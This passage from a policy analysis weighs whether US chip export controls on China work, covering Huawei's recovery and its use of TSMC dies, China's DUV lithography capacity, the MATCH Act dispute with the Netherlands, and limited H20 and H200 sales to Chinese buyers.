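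Chinese developers do not seem to have abandoned Nvidia so far. On the August 2026 call, Kress named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese open models among those that run on Nvidia's hardware. But anyone can adapt an open model to Nvidia chips, so her list is weak evidence of which chips the models' developers used in China.

Nvidia would probably keep those developers only if it sold enough chips to remain their everyday choice. A few thousand H200s would not be enough, but larger sales would add substantially to China's computing power, which the AEI scholars want to prevent.

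## Huawei as a test of whether controls speed up Chinese innovation

Huawei is ITIF's main evidence that controls push Chinese companies to develop their own technology sooner. In an October 2025 study for ITIF, Rodrigo Balbontin concludes that Huawei is more innovative now than before the United States tried to cut off its supplies.

Huawei's leaders agree that the controls have sped up Chinese innovation. Its rotating chairman credited American restrictions with strengthening China's chip supply chain, according to *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked reporters in October 2026 to pass on his thanks to Donald Trump, according to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). But both men have a reason to say this, because Huawei gains if Washington decides that controls are futile.

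The argument that controls speed up Chinese innovation conflates three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that controls made Chinese firms put more effort into research, that those firms became more innovative, and that they narrowed the gap with the world's best. A company can double its research budget and still fall behind because its competitors improve faster or because it spends the money replacing parts it used to buy.

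### What American suppliers lost

Balbontin estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. He estimates that payments to American suppliers made up about 33 percent of Huawei's operating costs before the controls, and assumes 15 percent afterwards because Washington still licensed some sales, such as older Qualcomm phone chips. He calculates the lost sales as the difference between what Huawei would have bought without the controls and what it did buy.

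What Huawei would have bought depends on how fast it would have grown and whether it was already giving up American suppliers. Balbontin tries two assumptions for each:

| Huawei's sales | American suppliers keep their 33 percent | American suppliers' share falls to zero by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| As they actually were | $43.3 billion | $33.9 billion |
| Growing like those of five Western companies | $46.9 billion | $36.9 billion |

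The headline estimate of $43.3 billion is the lowest of the four, but the true loss could be smaller. The estimate implies that Huawei would have spent about $20 billion a year with American firms, although it reported spending only $11 billion in 2018. At $11 billion a year, the loss would be about $24 billion. Anecdotal reports put American suppliers' actual share after the controls at 5 to 10 percent, not 15, which would raise that loss to between $31 billion and $37 billion. Balbontin's total is therefore plausible, but it is not a minimum. It also leaves out whatever American firms sold to Honor after Huawei gave up that business, which would offset part of the loss.

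A loss of $33.9 billion over four years averages about $8.5 billion a year, less than 3 percent of American chip firms' worldwide sales in 2024. Some suppliers depended on Huawei much more than others. Huawei provided 13 percent of revenue each at the memory maker Micron and the radio chip maker Qorvo, but only 4 percent at Broadcom.

Balbontin's best example of an American company losing sales to a foreign competitor is Teradyne, which makes chip-testing machines. Huawei switched from Teradyne to Advantest, a Japanese rival that the controls did not restrict. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, while Teradyne's fell by a similar amount. Advantest also increased its research spending by about half, while Teradyne's fell after adjusting for inflation.

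The study does not show how much of this was due to Huawei. Teradyne's revenue fell from $3.7 billion in 2021 to $2.7 billion in 2023, but the United States had already tightened its controls on Huawei in 2020.

### How far Huawei has recovered

Huawei kept its position in telecom equipment but lost most of its smartphone business, and it has won back only part of that.

| Huawei's share of | Before or early in the controls | Low point | Latest figure in the study |
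|---|---|---|---|
| World telecom equipment market | 29% (2018) | Not given | 31% (2024) |
| World smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | Almost zero | 4% (end of 2024) |
| Chinese smartphone sales | 38% (2020) | About 5% (2021) | About 18% (April 2025) |
| World market for smartphone processors | 16% (mid-2020) | Zero (2022) | 4% (early 2025) |

The telecom figures come from the study's main text, which cites market research. A summary box in ITIF's PDF instead gives 34 percent for 2024, without a source, but it also shows a two-point gain from 2018. Part of the fall in Huawei's phone sales in China reflects its sale of Honor, since Huawei and Honor together averaged 29 percent of the market in 2022–24.

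Huawei's smartphones were more vulnerable than its mobile network equipment because they need large numbers of advanced chips. Buyers outside China also expect Google's app store, which Huawei could no longer offer. Huawei had ordered many 7 nm chips from TSMC for its network equipment before losing access. The state-owned operator China Mobile was also a dependable customer, choosing Huawei to supply 60 percent of its 5G network stations in 2021.

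Huawei recovered mostly in China, which provided 59 percent of its revenue in 2019 and 71 percent in 2024. Balbontin writes that revenue rose 4 percent in China and fell 7 percent elsewhere over that period, but these figures fit the revenue shares only if they are annual rates. If so, revenue outside China shrank by about 30 percent in five years.

Huawei's most important new product was HarmonyOS, an operating system it released in August 2019. HarmonyOS runs on more than a billion devices, including phones, laptops and printers, and has replaced Windows on Huawei's new laptops. Balbontin considers it a direct threat to Google and Microsoft worldwide, though by his figures Google's Android and Apple's iOS still run nearly 99 percent of the world's smartphones. In September 2026, Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said the plan to take HarmonyOS to the global market was only preliminary, according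 to *余承东称华为自2019年以来为生存克服了许多困难，基本摆脱美国技术依赖* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

Huawei's research spending more than tripled after inflation between 2013 and 2020, growing faster than at any comparable company. Spending grew more slowly after the controls but reached record highs in 2023 and 2024, and Stan puts it at more than $27 billion a year. Huawei also spent a larger share of its revenue on research, averaging 20 percent in 2019–23, though this exaggerates the change because revenue fell after 2020. It added more than 17,000 research staff between 2019 and 2024.

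Balbontin traces Huawei's preparations to 2012, when a congressional committee called the company a security risk. In 2015 Huawei launched LiteOS, a forerunner of HarmonyOS, and joined SMIC, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre Imec in a venture to develop 14 nm manufacturing. Huawei's stock of raw materials, which includes electronic components, grew by 86 percent between 2017 and 2018. Fear of American restrictions may have prompted some of this work, but the 2019 listing cannot have started projects that began years earlier.

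The Chinese state helped Huawei throughout. By 2019, the company had received about $75 billion in grants, credit, tax breaks and cheap land. It then received more than 215 billion yuan (about $30 billion) to buy two chip plants and build at least three others. Beijing may have spent more because of the controls, but Huawei's recovery also depended on a level of state support that few companies could expect.

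### Huawei without the controls

American officials who hoped to destroy Huawei failed. But the company's survival does not show that the controls made it stronger, because no one can observe how it would have done without them. Huawei's revenue had grown two and a half times between 2011 and 2020, so returning to its earlier position could still leave it well behind where it would otherwise have been.

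According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chinese companies might already be using Huawei's AI chips widely if the United States had not intervened. Huawei planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm AI chip in 2020, just as Beijing was ordering government agencies and many state companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. The 2020 restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC before it could meet the demand, and Nvidia benefited. CSIS also thinks Huawei was on course to overtake the iPhone in China.

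This is a judgement by an institute that supports the controls, and Huawei might have failed for other reasons. But it fits the collapse of the phone business and Ren's reported comment to Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his earlier worries about the damage from export controls had eased. Even in Balbontin's model, Huawei would have grown somewhat more without the controls than it actually did.

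Huawei is also unusual because it had its own chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, and years to prepare. A smaller Chinese company that lost its suppliers without warning might have closed, and a study of Huawei would not reveal that.

### TSMC dies and Korean memory

Huawei's AI chips are weaker evidence of Chinese self-reliance than they first appear. The research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, and found dies made by TSMC and components from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

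Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC despite the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates 2.9 million, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs two dies, and CSIS's sources said about a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, so the stockpile was enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million working chips. SemiAnalysis concludes that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

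Huawei had stockpiled enough memory, mostly Korean, for more than a year of production. So much of the company's success in AI chips came from gaps and delays in the controls. Huawei designed the chips itself, but it was already good at chip design before 2019.

Balbontin writes that the American ban on Nvidia's H20 in January 2025 increased demand for Huawei's 910C almost immediately, but the ban came in April. The ban may well have brought customers to Huawei, as ITIF would expect, though many of them were buying a chip whose main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea.

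Huawei has also adapted to the controls, so leaks and stockpiles do not explain everything. Yu says Huawei began making its smartphone chips in China again in 2023. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, and the newer Ascend 950 depends much more on dies from SMIC. Huawei made those dies smaller, probably because SMIC gets a better yield from smaller ones. It also designed one version of the chip for a slower type of memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. However, SMIC still relies on foreign machines.

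### Chinese firms after the 2007 rule

A study of many companies can come closer to the missing comparison. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a US rule from June 2007, often called the China Military Catch-All Rule. It required American exporters of listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China.

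BIS had originally proposed to control 77 product categories. After public comments and a review, it removed 18 and kept 59. The authors compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. BIS had considered controlling the products that both groups bought, so the two groups should be more alike than importers and non-importers in general. The authors tracked the firms' imports, research and patents until 2013.

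| Outcome | Change at affected firms relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | Down 89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | Down 55.4% |
| Research spending | Up 49.1% |
| All patent applications | Up 41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | Up 65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | Up 41.6% |
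| Active inventors | Up 30.4% |
| Sales | Down 3.4% |
| Capital | Down 5.7% |

These results support ITIF's view that controls can prompt Chinese firms to do more research. Private companies accounted for most of the response, so it did not come only from state-owned firms following orders. But exporters in other countries did not make up for the lost American goods, whereas Long's model assumes that foreign sellers replace every lost sale.

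In the same study, Chinese suppliers' patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 percent, but from an average of only roughly 0.02 per firm a year. The increase was about 0.07 applications per firm a year. The list of suppliers of the controlled products comes from 2014 tax records, the earliest available. Some of these firms may have won their customers after 2007 because they had innovated, which would exaggerate the effect.

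The main comparison has weaknesses too. BIS considered military usefulness, how much the United States exported, and whether other countries sold the products when it chose the 18, so the choice was not random. If Beijing's own technology programmes favoured the 59 controlled products after 2007, the study's estimate of the American rule's effect would wrongly include some of the effect of those programmes. The study tried to account for such differences by matching firms on characteristics such as size, growth, and past research and patenting. Patent applications still rose in the matched sample, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

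More applications do not necessarily mean better technology. The number of applications that the patent office later approved also rose, which makes it less likely that the firms were merely copying foreign inventions. But the affected firms' sales fell, and the authors do not know whether the patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

The 2007 rule was narrower than today's AI chip controls, which matters for ITIF's argument. It applied when the buyer had a military purpose, although many exporters avoided other sales for fear of penalties. Today's controls cover every buyer in China and include foreign-made chips, so Chinese companies have a stronger reason to develop substitutes than they had in 2007.

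Chinese companies also have a harder task, because the controls now cover the machines needed to make substitutes. The 2007 study provides good evidence that controls can increase research, but little evidence about whether Chinese companies can catch up in advanced chips without those machines.

### Effort, innovation and the gap with the leaders

The evidence that controls increased research effort is fairly good. Research spending rose at the firms affected by the 2007 rule, and Huawei devoted a larger share of its revenue and staff to research after 2019. But Huawei's spending was growing even faster before the listing, so its budget alone does not show that the controls caused the increase.

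The extra patents after 2007 and Huawei's redesigned AI chip are also some evidence of more innovation. But much of Huawei's work replaced products it could previously buy. In 2023 it claimed to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. This work made the company less vulnerable, but it took up engineers who could otherwise have improved its products.

The claim that controls helped Huawei close the gap with the leaders has the least support. In 2018, Huawei and TSMC produced the first 7 nm phone chip with 5G support. When Huawei returned to making phone chips in China in 2023, it still used a 7 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years and expects that lag to last until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei is falling further behind because of the controls.

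ITIF has a better case if the comparison is between Chinese and foreign factories. SMIC began volume production of 14 nm chips in late 2019 and was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022. By cutting Huawei off from TSMC, the United States gave SMIC its most important customer, along with the money and experience to improve. The same policy could therefore set Huawei back while helping SMIC advance. Controls on chipmaking equipment work against that advance, so it makes sense that ITIF exempts them from its criticism.

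### Balbontin's recommendations

Balbontin recommends that Washington press more countries to ban Huawei's equipment, impose export controls only jointly with allies, and consider the effects on American firms before imposing them. Nine US allies still use Huawei's 5G equipment and have no plan to remove it completely.

A federal jury in New York convicted Huawei in November 2026 of bank fraud linked to Iran and of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Huawei rejects the verdicts. The convictions strengthen the original case for punishing the company, but they do not refute Balbontin's objection that the punishment cost American companies too much.

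The recommendation for joint controls has the best support. Teradyne's losses to Advantest show the risk of restricting only American companies. Huawei's history also suggests that controls do more damage when they cover foreign suppliers. HiSilicon's share of the global smartphone processor market peaked at 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020, a year after the Entity List decision. It fell to zero within about two years of the rules that stopped TSMC from making HiSilicon's chips.

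## An AEI estimate of what China can make with older machines

Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer in 2020, so its future AI chip production depends on how many dies SMIC can print without EUV machines. In their April 2026 report for AEI, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the immersion machines China bought in 2024 alone could support the production of several million 7 nm-class wafers. They want the United States and its allies to stop selling such machines to China and servicing them there. ITIF also favours equipment controls but has endorsed only part of what they propose.

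### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive film. Light spreads slightly on its way, which blurs lines that lie too close together. A standard formula gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At that limit, which real machines approach but do not reach, an immersion machine with 193 nm light would print a half-pitch of 36 nm, or one line every 72 nm. At the same limit, a standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light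 and an aperture of 0.33, would print one line about every 20 nm.

Despite the node's name, the finest wires on a 7 nm chip repeat roughly every 40 nm. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion machine needs multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, it prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each and removes the originals, leaving twice as many lines.

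Both methods take more time and spoil more dies. A second exposure must align to within a few nanometres of the first, and every added step can introduce defects. If each of 30 extra steps spoiled 1 percent of the dies, the factory would lose about a quarter of them. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, about a dozen layers of a 7 nm chip need two to four exposures each. They estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The disadvantage is greater at 5 nm, where they cite an estimate that SMIC's costs are 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

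They also write that multi-patterning would make no economic sense for TSMC or Samsung. That may be true at 5 nm, but TSMC's first 7 nm process, which entered volume production in 2018, used only immersion machines. SMIC was copying a method that had already worked commercially, so its 7 nm chips of 2022 are weaker evidence than they seem that it can make more advanced chips.

### From machines to wafers

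ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales that year, so Fedasiuk and Torres reckon that they bought about 90. They value these at $5 billion to $7 billion, or very roughly $65 million each. Most belong to a series that can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The lower speed, kept up every hour of the year, gives the ceiling for one machine:

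275 × 24 × 365 = 2.4 million passes

A pass is one exposure of one wafer. Fedasiuk and Torres get from this figure to "several million" wafers without showing the steps. They say that is far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI chips it reportedly shipped in 2025, most of which used TSMC dies. They conclude that China's several hundred DUV machines together will almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei reportedly wants in 2026.

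The AEI report's estimate is in wafers and Huawei's target is in dies, and the report does not convert between them. The rough conversion here uses the report's figures and the largest die a lithography machine can print, which is 26 by 33 millimetres. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If only 20 percent of them work, the pessimistic figure for 5 nm, each wafer gives 12 good dies and Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers to meet its target.

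| Immersion passes per wafer | Most wafers 90 machines could print in a year | Machines needed for Huawei's target, at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.4 million | 2 to 3 |
| 80 | 2.7 million | 4 to 5 |
| 160 | 1.4 million | 9 |

The middle row is based on the 80 or so lithography steps of a modern 7 nm chip, and the bottom row on twice as many. The top row is for a factory that prints the coarser half of the layers on cheaper machines, as factories often do. The figure of "several million" wafers is right only if SMIC does something similar. But even in the bottom row, Huawei's target would occupy only a tenth of the machines that China bought in a single year.

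No factory reaches the theoretical ceiling, because machines sit idle during maintenance, adjustment and gaps between batches. Chinese chipmakers also use immersion machines for memory and ordinary chips, and SMIC's 7 nm lines also make Huawei's phone chips. If the machines achieve half their theoretical output and only a fifth of them work on Huawei's AI chips, 18 machines would do the work of nine, which is still just enough. The several hundred machines in the rest of the fleet would add to that capacity.

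Fedasiuk and Torres are therefore probably right that China has enough lithography machines for Huawei's 2026 target. But if those machines could print many times the target, something else must be limiting production. The leading candidate is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The SemiAnalysis article that Fedasiuk and Torres cite on Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies names HBM as the bottleneck in its title. Multi-patterning also needs more etching, deposition and inspection, and a shortage of machines for any of these would limit SMIC however many ASML machines it owned. Low yield makes such shortages worse, because a factory that discards four out of five dies needs five times as much machine time per good die as one that discards none.

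If so, a ban on new lithography machines would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next year or so. It would have more effect if China tried to expand production greatly. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, making ten times Huawei's target would occupy about 180 machines, and 5 nm chips would need more passes per wafer. The AEI estimate therefore supports a ban more as a way to limit China's output around 2030 than as a way to get quick results.

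### The three remedies

Fedasiuk and Torres first want regulators to control lithography machines by what the machines can do, rather than by what the buyer says it will make. They suggest thresholds based on wavelength, aperture, immersion, and how accurately the machine aligns one exposure with the next. BIS already controls AI chips in a similar way. Under their proposal, officials would no longer have to prove that an exporter knew about misuse.

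A threshold low enough to stop 7 nm production would also stop much of the 28 nm production that Washington is willing to allow. Fedasiuk and Torres say that many DUV machines would remain legal. That is true by number, since 245 of the 374 DUV machines that ASML shipped in 2024 were not immersion machines, but the immersion machines are the more expensive ones.

They expect China to try buying a machine's parts separately through other countries. They would eventually extend the controls to vital components, but would control complete machines first because assembling one from parts is much harder than buying it whole.

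The second proposal is to replace rules that depend on the buyer's name with a presumption of denial for all of China. An unlisted company could no longer order a machine on behalf of a listed one. Fedasiuk and Torres want the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same rule in a binding public agreement. If diplomacy fails, they would, as a last resort, use the foreign direct product rule against Dutch machines, many of which contain light sources from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California.

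Finally, Fedasiuk and Torres want ASML to stop servicing the immersion machines already in China, work its engineers often do on site. Without a servicing ban, they write, the existing fleet could keep running indefinitely and undermine the other two measures. The calculation above strengthens that point, because China already has far more machines than Huawei needs. It also suggests that a ban would work slowly. Chinese factories could strip spare machines for parts to keep the others running, and their own engineers could learn some of the maintenance.

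Fedasiuk and Torres concede that, besides the risk of Chinese retaliation and friction with the Dutch, their proposals would reduce ASML's revenue, and that allies could see the use of American law against their companies as overreach. They think the controls are worth these drawbacks, which they do not quantify.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that covers much of the same ground, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the law itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also restrict servicing. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies'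 equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the main targets.

Fedasiuk and Torres say their proposals complement the bill, but the bill is harsher on allies. They want the administration to exhaust diplomacy before it uses the foreign direct product rule, while the bill sets a five-month deadline. After the January 2023 agreement, the Dutch took 20 months to bring advanced immersion machines fully under export controls.

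ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the bill the first major attempt by Congress to write export controls into law, which would make them almost impossible for an administration to change by itself. Supporters of denial have reason to want that after the reversals on the H20 and H200. But a law is also harder to correct, for instance if Chinese companies learn to make a machine that the law still forbids ASML to sell them.

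Senators Ricketts, Kim, Risch and Schumer, who come from both parties, introduced the Senate version in April 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but his claim overlooks the machines China already owns.

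Since the summer, the bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Senator Banks's office carried a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the main package of Senate amendments would include it. In early December, Congress had still not voted. According to *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a Dutch news agency report in Dagblad010, a vote is expected in mid-December, and the bill has almost no chance of defeat while it remains tied to the defence budget.

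The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it exceptionally unwise at a press appearance with the French president, and that on 4 December he announced a direct appeal to Congress. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own interest because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives this account in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying reporting by Politico.

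At the same meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls work and that there is "no leakage". Even if he is right, Fedasiuk and Torres's complaint stands, because it is about machines that ASML sold to China legally. A senior European official said that the White House had described the bill to the EU as an initiative of Congress alone, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

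### How far ITIF agrees

ITIF exempted the allied equipment controls from its May 2025 criticism because it thought they could slow China's whole chip and AI industry. It argued that it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish", meaning the equipment rather than the chips. The AEI scholars would probably agree. A country that cannot make good chips has to buy them, and the seller can refuse the next order.

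But ITIF singled out EUV machines, which China has never been able to buy. It did not mention older immersion machines or servicing, both of which Congress is now fighting over. It was also endorsing an agreement among allies, which fits Balbontin's later call for joint controls. The MATCH Act would produce joint controls by threatening the allies with American jurisdiction, so ITIF could support such controls and still oppose using that threat to get them.

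ITIF's reasoning could support either restricting or allowing sales of immersion machines. These machines print Huawei's dies, so they help China make its own chips, as an EUV machine would. They also earn their makers a great deal of money, and ITIF acknowledged that equipment controls impose real costs on American and allied toolmakers. It wanted to offset those costs by helping Western technology companies grow in friendly countries. It also expected equipment to be a choke point only "in the near term", because China may find ways around some of the barriers.

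If a ban on Nvidia's chips drives Chinese buyers to Huawei, a ban on ASML's machines should drive Chinese factories to Chinese toolmakers. ITIF can oppose the chip ban and support the machine ban only if machines are much harder to replace than chips. The argument that they are is strong for EUV machines but weaker for immersion machines, which use an older technology that Chinese companies are closer to copying.

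### The dispute over equipment bans

ASML makes this objection. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on its sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster, as Stanciuc reports. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the AEI report contains some support for the concern. As evidence that repurposed machines are a real risk, Fedasiuk and Torres cite a 28 nm immersion machine that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm chips. Their source, Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware, described it as the first homegrown Chinese machine of its kind, so no Dutch or American export rule would have stopped SMIC from getting it.

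The same example also counts against Dassen. Chinese engineers developed that machine while Chinese factories could buy dozens of ASML's immersion machines, so access to the better product did not make them give up, though they may have been preparing for a later ban. A machine still being tested is also far from ready to replace ASML's. Fedasiuk and Torres maintain that no other company can match the resolution or speed of ASML's machines, and a factory forced to use a worse machine makes fewer working chips until the machine improves.

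How much a ban helps Chinese toolmakers therefore depends on what their customers can do in the meantime. If ASML could no longer sell new machines but could still service old ones, Chinese toolmakers would gain a protected market while SMIC kept making chips on the ASML machines it already owns, which would be a poor outcome for Washington. A servicing ban would put pressure on SMIC sooner, but it would also make it more urgent than ever for Chinese toolmakers to succeed.

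Existing rules already create a separate problem with equipment makers in third countries. FDD Action (2026), which supports the MATCH Act, says that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, while Beijing uses front companies to get around the rules. ITIF makes a similar complaint about Teradyne's losses to Advantest. Common rules would remove that disadvantage and, in lithography, leave few foreign alternatives, because ASML and the Japanese makers dominate the market. But the more foreign supply the allies cut off, the more of the Chinese market goes to Chinese companies. Joint controls would therefore resolve the objection about third countries but not the one about China's own toolmakers, which they may strengthen.

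The cost to ASML seems to be shrinking. China provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024, nearly a third in 2025 and, according to 葉, about 20 percent now. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, half of China's present share. By ITIF's reasoning, some of that loss would come out of research. As with Nvidia, the size of the loss depends largely on whether other customers want the machines. TSMC and the memory makers cannot meet demand for AI chips and will need more equipment to expand, but immersion machines that Chinese factories would have used for ordinary chips may be harder to sell elsewhere.

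## What happened when the United States allowed some chip sales again

The Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of one AI chip to China in July 2025 and approved a much stronger one that December. ITIF expected such sales to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology and take customers from Huawei. The AEI scholars expected them to add to China's compute and so reduce the American lead. Both predictions depended on the chips reaching Chinese buyers. Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing let in only a small share.

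### The H20 in 2025

Wu writes in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* that after October 2023 the H20 was the only AI accelerator designed to be sold legally in China. Brookings reports that the chip earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's new models. In April the US government stopped the sales by requiring a licence. Nvidia announced on 15 July that sales could resume, and in August the administration granted licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete".

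Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* objected that a plan to keep China dependent on American AI technology did not fit Beijing's push for self-reliance. The objection soon proved right when Chinese authorities, citing security concerns, told AI companies not to buy the H20. ITIF says a ban on buying Nvidia products came in September. Nvidia then stopped making the chip. Brookings writes that Nvidia never sold any H20s under the new policy, but Nvidia's accounts show about $60 million in licensed sales. Nvidia had earned at least 200 times as much from the chip in 2024.

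### The H200 decision and the 25 percent charge

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Lewis (2026) writes in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* that Trump had first considered selling China a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. The H200 was still a large step up from the H20, whose performance Morgan Stanley put 75 percent below the H200's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security*.

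BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued on 13 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level, if the exporter met several conditions. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales could not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips over a network.

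The cap was generous. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that it would have allowed about 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents with a similar AMD chip included. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, though it called that estimate very uncertain. It also considered the safeguards almost unenforceable, because a Chinese cloud company would have to report its customers to Washington even when the Communist Party didn't want it to.

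The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so on 14 January Trump imposed the 25 percent charge as a tariff on imports of the H200 and the AMD chip. The tariff applies when the chips are meant for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the BIS rule requires testing in the United States, so every chip bound for China has to enter the United States first and incur the tariff. CNAS suggests that the testing requirement may exist partly for this purpose.

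ITIF supported the sales but opposed the charge, which it said would take money from the research that the sales were supposed to fund. It wanted the administration to press Beijing for market access in trade talks instead. ITIF also argued that China did not need the H200 to compete, because it had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and a surplus at home. This argument fits poorly with ITIF's other claim, that strong Chinese demand for the H200 offered a chance to keep China dependent. Later prices support the claim that demand was strong.

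Supporters of denial also made clear predictions. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the research institute IAPS, concluded that sales at the cap would seriously boost China's most advanced AI work and partly benefit military users. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also expected the H200 to help Chinese companies train their most advanced models in the short term.

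### How many chips China received

Beijing never published a ban. CNAS cites reports from January 2026 that customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter China. The reports also said that other officials told technology companies not to buy the chip "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for research and universities. On the day BIS issued its rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was already saying that China was rejecting the chip.

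None of the ten approved buyers had received a chip by mid-May. Trump said this was "because they chose not to". Brookings concluded in June that American companies had lost their entire share of China's AI chip market and had no prospect of regaining it.

The first half of that verdict was out of date within a month. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that Chinese firms had bought "a small quantity" of H200s. The Information, a technology publication, reported the same month that Chinese officials would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese chips for inference, the running of finished models.

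AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story of 6 November, gives newer figures. It reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large imports.

Nvidia's sales figures give a rough upper limit on licensed deliveries. In the quarter to 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. At the $27,000 per chip reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, that is about 90,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter add at most another 33,000 or so. Some of these chips may have stayed in Hong Kong, since Nvidia counts customers there as Chinese.

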